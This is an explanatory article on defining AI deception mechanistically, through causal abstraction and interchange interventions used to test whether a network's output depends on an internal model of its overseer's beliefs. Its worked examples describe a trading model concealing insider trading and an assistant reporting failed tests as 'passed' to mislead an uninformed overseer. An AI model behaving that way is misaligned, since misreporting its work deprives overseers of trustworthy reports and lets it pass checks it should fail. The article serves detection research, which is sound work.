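# Defining deception in neural networks by an internal model of another agent's beliefs

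## What the criterion says and the problem it answers

Researchers disagree about what counts as deception by a neural network, a program that learns a task by adjusting large numbers of numerical weights. Some definitions depend on how a system's output affects the people who read it. Under the criterion described here, which concerns how the output is produced, a network deceives when it uses an internal model of what another agent believes to choose its output, and does so in order to change that belief. The other agent is usually an overseer, the person or system that receives the network's output and judges or supervises it. The definition matters to AI safety mainly because a network that could change its overseer's beliefs in this way might pass safety tests that it ought to fail.

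A misleading output, taken alone, is poor evidence that a system works in this way. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes a system that generates the statement "I … trade on insider information. I … admit this to the user" and fills each gap with "will" or "will not" by an independent coin flip. If the coins are fair, a quarter of the outputs will read "I will trade on insider information. I will not admit this to the user", which looks like deceit. But the choice of whether to admit the trade doesn't depend on the choice of whether to make it, and neither depends on what the user might come to think.

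Weighting the coins does not make the system deceptive. If each coin favours its guilty side nine times in ten, the incriminating statement appears in 81 per cent of runs, but nothing in the system selects it for being misleading. Shkolnikov comments that a biased coin only imports a bias from outside, and that the deceitful structure of the sentence came from the human who wrote the template.

### The traditional definition

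Most obviously, the coins have no intention to deceive. Dictionary definitions do not always require one. The Oxford English Dictionary defines "deceive" as "to cause to believe what is false", and Mahon, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, explains why many philosophers find this too broad. Under it, a white object that looks red in a certain light would deceive. So would a speaker who announces a talk on Lewis, meaning the philosopher David Lewis, if a listener thinks of C. S. Lewis. The traditional definition excludes both cases by requiring the deceiver to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. On this definition, "deceive" is a success verb, so a person who tries to mislead and fails has not deceived anyone.

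Under this definition, a deceiver can tell the truth. In one of Mahon's examples, Pavel is going to Pinsk and tells Trofim so. He expects Trofim, who distrusts him, to conclude that he must be going to Minsk. A test for deception that only looked for false statements would miss this, because the deception lies in how Pavel expects Trofim to interpret a true one.

The words "intentionally", "knows" and "believes" make all this difficult to apply to a neural network. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that it is highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs, goals or intentions in the relevant sense. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a practical difficulty as well. An observer who knows what an agent wants and sees what it does can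 often infer what it believes. This works fairly well with animals, because feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses at their motives. With a language model, the observer is unsure of both the wants and the beliefs. The model's apparent beliefs also change with the wording of the prompt, and a model that only converses takes no separate actions that could contradict its words.

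One response is to weaken the definition until it mentions no inner states of the deceiver, which makes it a behavioural definition. Another is to keep requiring inner states and look for ones that function as beliefs and intentions, whatever else they lack. Williams and colleagues observe that anyone who hopes to detect deception from a model's internals already assumes the second kind of definition. The criterion is also of this kind, so it needs a vocabulary for describing what goes on inside a model.

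### Inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which performs a calculation fixed by training. The numbers the model computes while processing a particular text are its activations. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer reads a running total at every token's position, called the residual stream, and adds its own result to it. Later layers receive the results of earlier layers through the residual stream, so researchers looking for a stored belief often look there.

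After the last layer, the model has a score for every token that could come next. A further step then picks one, either by taking the highest score or by a weighted random draw. With a random draw, a model whose scores strongly favour the truthful answer will still sometimes produce the false one. Shkolnikov therefore looks for a preference in the ordering of the scores and does not count the drawn token as evidence of one.

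The most common tool for reading a model's activations is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to recover some property from them, such as whether the sentence the model has just read is true. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. According to Williams and colleagues, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann raised this objection to early claims to have found beliefs with probes. Levinstein and Herrmann argued that a state that carries information is a belief only if the system uses it, so that it drives behaviour in a way that suits its content.

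### The three conditions

In plain words, a mechanism in a network is deceptive when:

1. it has an internal state that stands for what the overseer believes, as distinct from what is true;
2. it selects outputs by their predicted effect on that belief;
3. both of these are facts about what causes the output, and not just a convenient description of it.

Suppose a trading model has acted on an inside tip and must now report to its manager. The facts about the trade are the same whether or not the manager has heard of the tip, but the belief variable, the model's internal state that represents what the manager believes, has to differ between the two cases. If nothing inside the model differs, or if the only relevant state records what really happened, the model may still write a false report, but it does so without using a representation of anyone's beliefs.

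Selecting outputs by their effect also requires a predicted belief, which is what the manager would believe after reading a given report. A system can track someone's beliefs without ever using them this way. It can also mislead people regularly without predicting anything about them, as in Smith and colleagues' example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The owner has acquired a false belief, but the dog may only have learned that whining gets it into the garden. They contrast the dog with a bluffing poker player, who has a view of how the opponent will interpret the bet and would have bet differently with a different view. They call only the bluff complex deception, in which an agent acts because of the effect the action will have on another's mental state.

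The dog's response to a sceptical owner would help to tell the cases apart. If the dog keeps whining at someone who plainly does not believe it, habit is the more likely explanation. Smith and colleagues also mention a language model that other researchers trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. The model reliably misleads Alice, but very probably contains nothing that represents what she thinks.

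The causal condition is the most demanding of the three, and it departs furthest from how people ordinarily talk about machines. People say that a program "thinks" a file is missing, and the phrase is useful if it helps them predict what the program will do. Smith and colleagues deliberately adopt this attitude, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and hold that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having the belief predicts its behaviour. On their account an explicit internal representation may be sufficient for a belief but is not necessary, whereas the criterion requires one. If an experimenter altered the state that stands for the manager's belief and left the rest of the input alone, the trading model's report would have to change in the way that the hypothesised algorithm predicts. Causal abstraction, the theory behind such tests, starts from an algorithm, which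 *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) writes as a graph of variables that an experimenter can set.

A mechanism can meet all three conditions without deceiving anyone. A good teacher, for example, keeps track of what a pupil believes and chooses the explanation that will change it. The result is deception only if the induced belief is false.

Even this addition is not enough, because a misinformed teacher also induces false beliefs, in good faith. The traditional definition excludes the teacher by requiring that the deceiver know or believe that the induced belief is false, and calling a network deceptive needs some similar requirement. How strong it should be is debatable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses Michael, who has no opinion about the state of a bridge but convinces Gertrude that it is safe, when it is in fact dangerous. Some philosophers say that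 he deceives her, so they require only that the deceiver not believe the claim is true. For language models this weaker requirement seems safer, since a model might produce whatever the overseer will find convincing without carrying any information about whether it is true.

It is also unclear whether concealment meets the false-belief requirement. If the trading model leaves the tip out of its report, the manager may end up with no belief about tips at all. Philosophers disagree about whether preventing a true belief is deception or only withholding information. Concealment can meet the first two conditions, because a model can choose silence for its effect on the manager's belief, just as it can choose a false sentence. Whether the omission counts as deception then depends on how strictly one reads "false belief".

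### Where the parts come from

The criterion appears to have no canonical statement. Its parts come from several works, mostly from 2025 and 2026, which agree on much but set slightly different requirements.

They build on an earlier and much looser definition. *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023), from Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone else, human or machine, a false belief in order to achieve some end. "Strategic" here means goal-directed rather than random. This excludes the coins, and Apollo Research also excludes the pathological liar who tells many people many incoherent things. The definition requires an attempt but not success, which is sensible for anyone inspecting a mechanism, because whether an attempt works depends partly on the overseer. But it does not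 specify what would have to be going on inside a system for its behaviour to count as goal-directed.

Angelou and Smith (2025) gave a more specific answer in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, a post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum. They write that strategic deception implies "a causal dependence on the model's own beliefs about what other agents think" (the belief variable) and about what those agents will think in response to what the model does (the predicted belief). In their view, a model trained always to say that the sky is green does not count as strategically deceptive by default, because it would say so regardless of what it thought its listeners believed.

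Angelou and Smith are much less confident that an investigator could find such beliefs as identifiable states inside a network. They point out that deception is described in terms of beliefs and desires, whereas research on the insides of models describes algorithms, and nobody has shown that the two kinds of description match up piece by piece. For example, a chess program that searches through possible continuations can be said to know that one move is better than another, though no single variable holds that knowledge. The criterion takes its account of what deception depends on from their post, but adds the requirement that the belief be a state one can locate and alter. Their post gives reasons to doubt that every deceiver would meet this requirement.

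Thormann's 2026 draft, *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, comes closest to the full criterion. It defines deception in terms of belief-like and desire-like states, and the definition implies that a deceiver must track what others believe. Thormann identifies those states by the function that design or training gave them, whereas the criterion identifies them by what happens when an experimenter changes them.

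The criterion takes from Shkolnikov the requirement that misleading the recipient must help to cause the choice of output. He defines deceit as an output that misrepresents what the system knows, produced with the intent both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective, which may come from outside the system. The three conditions also allow an outside objective. If a prompt tells a model to keep the manager ignorant, and the model works out for itself what the manager would infer from each possible report, it satisfies the conditions as fully as a model that arrived at the aim unprompted. The case is different when the prompt also supplies the misleading words. Shkolnikov compares this to a person reading aloud from a misleading script. The listener may be deceived, but the strategy came from the script, and the reader need not have considered the listener's beliefs.

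## When a neural network implements an algorithm

The third condition requires that a belief variable and a predicted belief cause the network's output. But a network consists of numbers and arithmetic, and no part of it is labeled "what the manager believes". To apply the condition, one has to know when a short algorithm accurately describes the arithmetic and when it is only a convenient story. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) raise the same question about people, asking when a causal model in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions is a faithful abstraction of one in terms of neurons.

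A network's outputs alone cannot show which algorithm it implements. Consider a network that takes three digits, a, b and c, and outputs their sum. It might add a and b first and then c, add b and c first and then a, or look up the total in a table of all thousand possible inputs. Its outputs would be the same in every case. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021), the source of this example, describes an experiment that could confirm the hypothesis that the network computes S = a + b at some internal location and then adds c.

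### Causal models

Both the network and the algorithm are causal models. A causal model has variables, each with a set of possible values, and mechanisms, which are functions that compute one variable's value from the values of others. The algorithm's variables are the inputs a, b and c, the intermediate sum S, and the output. The mechanism for S adds a and b, and the one for the output adds S and c.

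An intervention sets a variable to a value the experimenter chooses. It replaces that variable's mechanism with a constant and leaves all the other mechanisms unchanged. On the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. If the experimenter sets S to 9, the output becomes 12, but a and b are still 1 and 2, because effects only travel in the direction of the arrows. If the experimenter had only observed that S was 9, they could conclude that a and b add up to 9.

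Each activation in the network is a variable, and the weights determine the mechanisms. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers can measure and change all these variables with perfect precision, which they cannot do with brains, economies or the weather. In one sense, then, researchers already have every causal fact about a network, but not in a form that a person can understand.

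### Intervening and translating

L (low-level) denotes the network, and H (high-level) denotes the algorithm. Comparing them requires a function τ that translates states of L into states of H. Given all the network's activations, τ returns a value for each of the algorithm's variables. A second function, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm.

Now take an input and an intervention on the network. There are two ways to get from these to a state of the algorithm. The experimenter can carry out the intervention, let the network finish, and translate the activations that result. Or the experimenter can translate the input and the intervention at the start, and run the algorithm instead. The central requirement of causal abstraction is that both routes always lead to the same state. In symbols,

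τ(L(u, i)) = H(τ′(u), ω(i))

for every input u and every permitted intervention i. Here L(u, i) is the state that the network reaches on u under i, and τ′ is the translation for inputs. This is Beckers and Halpern's form of the equation, in simpler notation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use an equivalent one in which supplying an input is itself a kind of intervention.

The equation is too easy to satisfy if one can choose τ and ω separately, as an earlier definition by Rubenstein and colleagues allowed. Beckers and Halpern show this with two small models. In the first, the variable X₂ copies X₁. In the second, neither variable affects the other. Suppose the only permitted interventions set X₁ in the first model and set both variables to the same value in the second. If we pair the interventions that set the same value, each model counts as an abstraction of the other, although only the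 first contains a causal link.

Their remedy is to derive ω from τ. To find the counterpart of an intervention on the network, they apply τ to all the network states consistent with it. If the result is exactly the set of algorithm states in which certain variables have certain values, the counterpart is to set those variables to those values. Otherwise the intervention has no counterpart.

One of Beckers and Halpern's examples has 99 voters in three groups of 33, and a high-level model that records only each group's total. Fixing all 33 votes in a group corresponds to setting its total in the high-level model, but fixing a single vote as a "yes" corresponds to nothing there, because it only rules out a total of zero. Beckers and Halpern also require every state of the algorithm to correspond to at least one state of the network. Without this rule, the algorithm could contain more detail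 than the network it is supposed to simplify.

### Constructive abstraction

Researchers studying neural networks mostly use a stricter relation called constructive abstraction, which Beckers and Halpern expect to be the most useful in practice. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes it as perhaps the paradigmatic notion of causal abstraction, and as the strongest one that Beckers and Halpern define.

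Suppose the algorithm has variables Y₁ to Yₙ. A constructive abstraction divides the network's variables into n + 1 non-overlapping groups. For each i from 1 to n, group i corresponds to Yᵢ and has a map τᵢ from the group's activations to a value of Yᵢ. The last group, which may be empty, contains the network variables that the algorithm leaves out. The full translation τ consists of the maps τ₁ to τₙ, each applied to its own group. The equation must still hold, and every possible intervention on the algorithm must have a counterpart in the network.

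Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that any such translation breaks down into three operations: ignoring some variables, merging the rest into groups, and then merging values that make no difference. They illustrate the last with the philosopher Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Since crimson and scarlet have the same effect on the bird, a model of its behaviour can treat them as one value. Merging is legitimate only when the merged settings have the same effect. Beckers and Halpern point out that one cannot replace three variables with their sum if two settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes.

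The algorithm can have far fewer connections than the network. If every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, the neurons that hold S, the sum a + b, also receive c, and their activations may even correlate with it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues explain that this does not count against the hypothesis that the network implements the algorithm. S does not depend on c in the algorithm, so if the abstraction holds, any trace of c in those neurons plays no causal part in the answer.

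### Swapping one sum for another

Setting S to 9 is harder in the network than in the algorithm, because nobody knows in advance which pattern of activations represents 9. An interchange intervention takes the pattern from another run. The experimenter first runs the network on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and records the activations at the suspected location of S. The experimenter then runs the network on the base input, (1, 2, 3), but replaces the activations at that location with the recorded ones and lets the later layers run as usual. In the algorithm, the same swap sets S to 4 + 5 = 9 and leaves c at 3, so the network should output 12 if it implements the algorithm.

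Twelve is the wrong answer to both inputs, since the base numbers add up to 6 and the source numbers to 15. This makes it much better evidence than just any change of output, because overwriting activations in the middle of a network can damage it, and a damaged network will often give a different answer. An output of 15 would also be weak evidence, because it would appear if the location held the finished total or if the swap had carried over everything about the source input. To produce 12, the later layers have to combine something from the source with something from the base in the way the algorithm does.

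Even so, one result of this kind does not identify the algorithm. A location that held b + c would also produce 12, because 5 + 6 + 1 = 12, and so would one that held a + c. A different source input, such as (4, 7, 9), would produce a different output under each hypothesis. The base input is (1, 2, 3) throughout this table.

| What the location holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 9) |
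|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| a + b | 12 | 14 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| b + c | 12 | 17 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 20 |

The hypothesis therefore has to hold for every pair of inputs, which means a million pairs when each input is three digits. If the network and the algorithm agree on every pair, and also agree when the experimenter swaps c at its own location, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) states the underlying principle that having a causal structure is "a matter of satisfying a number of counterfactual statements" about interventions.

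Borrowed activations also determine most of the alignment map, the function that specifies which activations correspond to which variable of the algorithm. The experimenter only has to choose a location in the network and specify how the network's inputs correspond to the algorithm's. The pattern at that location on the input (4, 5, 6) then counts as S = 9, because S has that value on the same input. If two inputs with different values of S produce the same pattern, no consistent translation exists, and the hypothesis fails for that location. The method also doesn't assign values to patterns that no input produces, because there is no run to borrow them from.

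*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to a full-sized language model, Llama-3.1-8B, as it answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" In one example, the base question asks for the month two months after April (June), and the source question asks for the month six months after October (April). If the experimenter replaces only the base question's starting month with the source question's, the output should be December, two months after October, which again answers neither question. At the best location the researchers found, such swaps produced the predicted month more than 95 per cent of the time.

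### When the match is imperfect

That percentage is an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction. If the base and source inputs are always identical, the swap changes nothing, and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

An IIA score depends on which pairs of inputs are used to compute it. If the algorithm predicts that a swap will leave the output unchanged, the network would match that prediction even if the swap were made at an irrelevant location. Geiger, Lu and colleagues therefore focus on pairs for which the algorithm predicts that the swap will change the output.

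IIA is a special case of approximate abstraction, which replaces the strict equation with a measure of how closely it holds. In Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues' version, a researcher chooses a way to score the similarity of two states of the algorithm, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic to summarise the scores. For IIA, the score is 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise, and the statistic is the average. The researcher can then set a cutoff and call anything above it an approximate abstraction, though the theory gives no rule for choosing it.

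*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers et al., 2019) defines approximation using the largest discrepancy, whereas IIA uses an average. The choice could matter a great deal for deception, because a network that departs from the algorithm on one pair in a thousand has an almost perfect average, yet that pair might be the case an overseer cares about. The paper also proves that when the translation is constructive, one can always split an approximate abstraction into a modified low-level model that the algorithm abstracts exactly and the difference between that model and the real one.

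The first large test by Geiger, Lu and colleagues treated partial success differently. They trained BERT, an early transformer, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". Their high-level model compares the two sentences phrase by phrase and combines the results into one of these three answers. They sampled 1,000 examples, made swaps on all one million ordered pairs, and looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap came out as predicted.

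In BERT, which got 88 per cent of the test questions right, almost every step of the algorithm had a set of significant size. The sets were much smaller in an older type of network, which got only 46 per cent right. The explanation holds only within those sets, so this is evidence that BERT partly implemented the algorithm. How BERT handled the remaining examples is unknown.

### What a probe shows and what a swap shows

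The same study compared probes with swaps. One step of the algorithm determines how the object nouns of the two sentences, with any adjectives, are related, as in "odd idea" and "idea". Geiger, Lu and colleagues could read this relation with probes at nearly all the locations they examined. Correcting for what a probe can learn by itself made no real difference to this result, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few of these locations.

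Suppose the addition network copies a + b into neurons that no later layer uses. A probe could read the sum from those neurons without error, but if an experimenter swapped their activations, the output would still be 6. The swap tests whether the network uses this copy of the sum, which the probe cannot do. A swap could likewise distinguish a model that only carries information about what its manager believes from one that uses that information to write its report.

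A failed swap is harder to interpret. The network may not use the information, it may hold a second copy elsewhere, or the experimenter may have swapped the wrong part of the activations. This last problem is common enough that researchers have developed a method to address it.

### Distributed alignment search

Constructive abstraction assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons, but trained networks are rarely organized this way. They tend to spread each piece of information over many neurons that also carry other information, so swapping the values of a few neurons slightly changes many variables at once.

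Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give a small example, a network that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Two neurons in the middle hold the two input values, but in a coordinate system rotated by 20 degrees. For the input (1, 0) their activations are about 0.94 and −0.34, and for (0, 1) they are about 0.34 and 0.94. Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 0), and an experimenter wants to replace only the base's first value with the source's. The network should then output 1, as it would for the input (1, 1), although the right output for both the base and the source is 0.

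Swapping the first neuron does not achieve this. It leaves both neurons at 0.94, which corresponds to input values of about 0.56 and 1.20, and the output stays at 0. But if the experimenter rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, swaps the first coordinate and rotates them forward again, the neurons are at about 1.28 and 0.60, and the output is 1. The weights are the same in both experiments, so the first swap failed only because the experimenter made it in the wrong coordinates.

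In this example the angle is known from the start. In a trained network nobody knows the right rotation, and the activations have many more than two dimensions. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds the rotation by training:

1. The researcher picks a location in the network, a variable of the high-level model, and a number k, which is how many dimensions the variable may occupy.
2. The network runs on a base input and a source input, giving two lists of activations, h and g, at that location.
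3. A rotation expresses both lists in new coordinates.
4. The first k coordinates of h take the values that they have in g, and the others stay as they are.
5. The reverse rotation returns the result to the original coordinates, and the network finishes its run.
6. The researcher compares the output with what the high-level model predicts for the same swap, and gradient descent adjusts the rotation to reduce the error.

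These steps repeat over many pairs. Feucht and colleagues write the swap as a single formula,

h′ = h + R(Rᵀg − Rᵀh)

where R is a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length one. Rᵀg and Rᵀh are the coordinates of the two lists along those directions. The formula removes the base input's part along them and inserts the source input's part. Since the other directions do not change, there is no need to write out the whole rotation.

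Training changes only R and leaves the network's weights fixed. If the weights could change too, the procedure might create the algorithm it was meant to detect. Researchers sometimes want to create the algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* uses interchange interventions to train a network to have a chosen causal structure.

Feucht and colleagues used this method to trace a calculation through Llama. They intervened at the last token of the question, on subspaces of up to 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and ordinary addition. Just before one step in layer 18, swapping the starting month worked almost every time. Just after that step, the IIA for the starting month was about 80 points lower and swapping the answer began to work, so the model had evidently combined its two inputs there.

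Feucht and colleagues could also tell that Llama was doing ordinary addition. When they inserted its result for "six months after August" into a plain addition problem, the model tended to output 14, which is 6 + 8, and never output a month. The predicted sum came out in over 60 per cent of cases, counting those where the model oddly gave 114 in place of 14. The most obvious pattern in the activations would have suggested the wrong algorithm, because Llama represents the months in a circle and could have found the answer by moving round it. Probes did not reliably find a circle at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition.

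Llama often gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong. Yet swaps from the months questions it got wrong into an addition problem produced the correct sum 63 per cent of the time. Llama had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month, which a person could not have known from the wrong answer alone.

DAS searches for a subspace that passes the test, so success on its training pairs is weak evidence, and the IIA that matters is the one on new pairs. The form of the map also matters. A rotation is a fairly modest change of coordinates, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that with no limit on the map, almost any network can pass as an implementation of almost any algorithm.

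### Implementing and representing

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that a system implements an algorithm just if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system under some suitable translation. A translation here is a redescription of the system that loses no information, such as the 20-degree rotation. In their view, the relation that the methods above test for is what it is to implement an algorithm, and there is no further question of what it is to have one.

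Geiger, Harding and Icard's main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of items and has to say whether both pairs have the same relation, either matching or mismatched. A pair of matching shapes goes with a pair of matching faces, and a mismatched pair goes with another mismatched pair. The obvious algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second, and compares the two results. Earlier work had found no set of neurons in a trained network that matched these steps directly, but the algorithm fitted after the network's activations were rotated. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore count the network as implementing the algorithm.

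Geiger, Harding and Icard also suggest that internal states get their content from their role in the algorithm, taking the meaning of inputs and outputs for granted. For example, the variable for the second pair represents "these two faces have the same expression" because of what sets it and what it affects. They mostly reverse the order proposed by some philosophers, who hold that a system must have representations before it can compute anything ("no computation without representation").

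On one account, a state must meet three requirements to represent something. It must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information in the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the thing. The trading model's belief variable would meet the first requirement if its value varied with whether the manager had heard of the tip, and the second if the model's report depended on that value. Neither can be established by examining the state in isolation, because the same pattern of activations might represent the manager's belief in one algorithm and the facts of the trade in another.

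The possibility of error is the most awkward of the three. Suppose the trading model tracks its manager's beliefs well, except that it treats any email as read once it is sent. A simple algorithm with a variable for "what the manager believes" fits the model imperfectly, and we would naturally say the model is sometimes wrong about the manager. But a more complicated algorithm, with a variable for "what the manager would believe if every email were read", fits it exactly, and on that description the model makes no mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a case of this form and conclude that to say a system misrepresents something, we seem to have to prefer some abstractions to others that fit better. One reason they give for such a preference is that simpler algorithms may be better at predicting what a system will do next.

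A true claim that a network implements an algorithm can still be a poor explanation. If a child has learned to compare shapes and faces by the simple algorithm, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows that point up or down. If the child fails with arrows, the original test did not measure the ability it was meant to measure. The same problem can arise with a belief variable. Swaps across a thousand prompts about managers might show that a state represents what the manager believes, but the model might not use that state when it reports to a regulator.

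## The deceptive algorithm written out, and the tests it must pass

An interchange intervention can only test an algorithm that has been written out, and so far the trading model's algorithm exists only in outline. With a smaller example and invented numbers, we can write out every step and check every prediction by hand.

An AI assistant has run software tests, and they failed. It must report either "passed" or "failed" to its overseer. The overseer already has some credence b (a degree of belief from 0 to 1) that the tests passed. An overseer who knows they failed has b = 0, one who knows nothing about the result has b = 0.5, and one who is convinced they passed has b = 1.

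An overseer with no information mostly believes the report, so their credence rises to 0.9 after "passed" and falls to 0.1 after "failed". An overseer who has already made up their mind keeps the same credence, and contradicting them carries a penalty of 0.2, for lost trust, say. The assistant scores each report by the credence the overseer would end up with, minus any penalty, and chooses the report with the higher score.

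| Overseer's credence b | Predicted belief after "passed" | Predicted belief after "failed" | Score of "passed" | Score of "failed" | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | "failed" |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | "passed" |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | "passed" |

The assistant admits the failure only to an overseer who already knows about it, and makes a false report in the other two cases. At b = 0.5, it reports "passed" because of the effect on the overseer's belief. At b = 1, the overseer will end up certain that the tests passed whatever the assistant reports, so only the penalty for disagreeing determines the report. That is closer to sycophancy than to deceit. Thormann points out that a language model may flatter users because contradicting them led to poor ratings, without aiming to give them a false belief. A test for deception should therefore start from b = 0.5.

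The difference would be visible in the assistant's behavior if the assistant could also say nothing and each report reduced its reward by 0.05. It would then stay silent at b = 0 and b = 1 and report only at b = 0.5, the one case in which a report would change what the overseer believes.

### The criterion as a causal model

Written as a causal model, the algorithm has five kinds of variable. E is what the input says about the overseer, such as which messages they have read. B is the belief variable. Pᵣ is the predicted belief after report r, so there is one for "passed" and one for "failed". G is the goal, which is +1 if the assistant is trying to raise the overseer's credence and −1 if it is trying to lower it. R is the report itself. The mechanisms are

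B = β(E)

Pᵣ = ρ(B, r)

R = the report r with the highest value of G × Pᵣ − c(B, r)

where β works out the overseer's credence, ρ predicts how a report will change it, and c is the cost of contradiction.

A network meets the criterion on a given set of inputs if some algorithm of this form is a constructive abstraction of it, under a suitably restricted alignment map, and if three things hold in the algorithm:

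1. B varies with what the overseer believes when the facts stay the same, and does not vary with the facts when the overseer's belief stays the same.
2. Each Pᵣ varies with B.
3. R varies with Pᵣ when B, G and the other predicted beliefs stay the same.

Without these requirements, a network that worked out the overseer's credence and then ignored it could pass. Under Geiger and colleagues' lenient definition of causal dependence, R depends on Pᵣ if a change in Pᵣ changes R for at least one setting of the remaining variables. A network that deceives only under one rare combination of circumstances would then qualify. That seems right for a definition, though an experimenter with a limited sample of inputs may never encounter that combination.

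The functions β, ρ and c can be very crude. This assistant can deceive people about only one proposition, but Thormann is willing to count as deceptive even a game-playing system that tracks only which moves will give its opponent a useful false belief.

### What each swap should do

Every swap in this table starts from a base input with b = 0.5, on which the assistant says "passed".

| What the experimenter replaces | Score of "passed" | Score of "failed" | Predicted report |
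|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.1 | "passed" |
| Belief variable, with its value from a b = 0 run | −0.2 | 0 | "failed" |
| Belief variable, with its value from a b = 1 run | 1 | 0.8 | "passed" |
| Predicted belief after "passed", with 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | "failed" |
| Predicted belief after "failed", with its value from a b = 1 run | 0.9 | 1 | "failed" |
| Goal, with its reverse | −0.9 | −0.1 | "failed" |

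If we swap in the belief variable from a b = 0 run, the assistant should admit the failure even though the input still describes an overseer who knows nothing. This would show that the report depends on a state that behaves like the overseer's belief, but not that the assistant predicts anything. The reports at b = 0.5 and b = 1 are the same, so a much simpler rule gets every belief swap right: say "failed" if the overseer knows of the failure, and "passed" otherwise. A system that follows this knowledge rule tracks what the overseer knows, but it does not choose its report by the report's effect.

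An experimenter can tell the two systems apart by swapping predicted beliefs between runs. If the predicted belief after "passed" is lowered to 0.05, "failed" has the higher score and the assistant should switch to it. None of the three kinds of run produces 0.05, so that value would have to come from another run, perhaps one with an overseer who distrusts everything the assistant reports. A run with b = 0 supplies 0, which should also make the assistant switch.

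The best evidence would come from swapping in the predicted belief after "failed" from a b = 1 run. The assistant says "passed" in both the base run and the source run, but after the swap it should say "failed", because 1 is higher than 0.9. The swap makes it predict, absurdly, that the word "failed" will completely convince the overseer that the tests passed. As with the 12 in the addition example, copying the answer from either run would give the wrong result. But with only two possible reports, a damaged network would often say "failed" by chance, so the experimenter also needs swaps that should not change the report, such as the belief swap from a b = 1 run.

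Reversing the goal requires a source run in which the assistant has some reason to make the software look bad. Thormann's definition similarly requires that a system's belief-like and desire-like states can vary independently and that different combinations cause different behaviour. A thermostat meets this requirement because one can change either the temperature it measures or its target, but an animal's alarm call does not if the same stimulus always triggers the same response.

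Thormann also suggests testing language models directly, by using a probe to find activations that represent another agent acquiring a true or false belief, then checking whether interfering with them makes the model worse at deceiving. A positive result would show that those activations matter for deception. The swaps are a more demanding test because each must produce a particular predicted report.

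### Other systems that give the same reports

Several systems that do not fit the criterion also output "passed" when the tests have failed. A script always outputs "passed". A mistaken system misreads the results as a pass and sincerely reports one. A cue rule outputs "failed" if the overseer has opened the failing log, and "passed" otherwise. The table also includes an honest reporter and the knowledge rule for comparison.

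| System | Overseer opened the log (b = 0) | Overseer knows nothing (b = 0.5) | Colleague said they passed (b = 1) | Colleague said they failed (b = 0) | Overseer misread the log as a pass (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive algorithm | "failed" | "passed" | "passed" | "failed" | "passed" |
| Script | "passed" | "passed" | "passed" | "passed" | "passed" |
| Honest reporter | "failed" | "failed" | "failed" | "failed" | "failed" |
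| Mistaken system | "passed" | "passed" | "passed" | "passed" | "passed" |
| Cue rule | "failed" | "passed" | "passed" | "passed" | "failed" |
| Knowledge rule | "failed" | "passed" | "passed" | "failed" | "passed" |

The script and the honest reporter are easy to exclude because neither changes its report when b goes from 0.5 to 0. The mistaken system behaves like the script until somebody corrects its mistake, and then it reports "failed".

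Stating in the prompt that the overseer knows the tests failed sets b to 0, but it also reveals the failure to the assistant. An honest assistant that had mistakenly believed the tests passed would then say "passed" to an uninformed overseer and "failed" to an informed one, as the deceptive algorithm does. To avoid this, every version of the prompt has to state the failure equally plainly.

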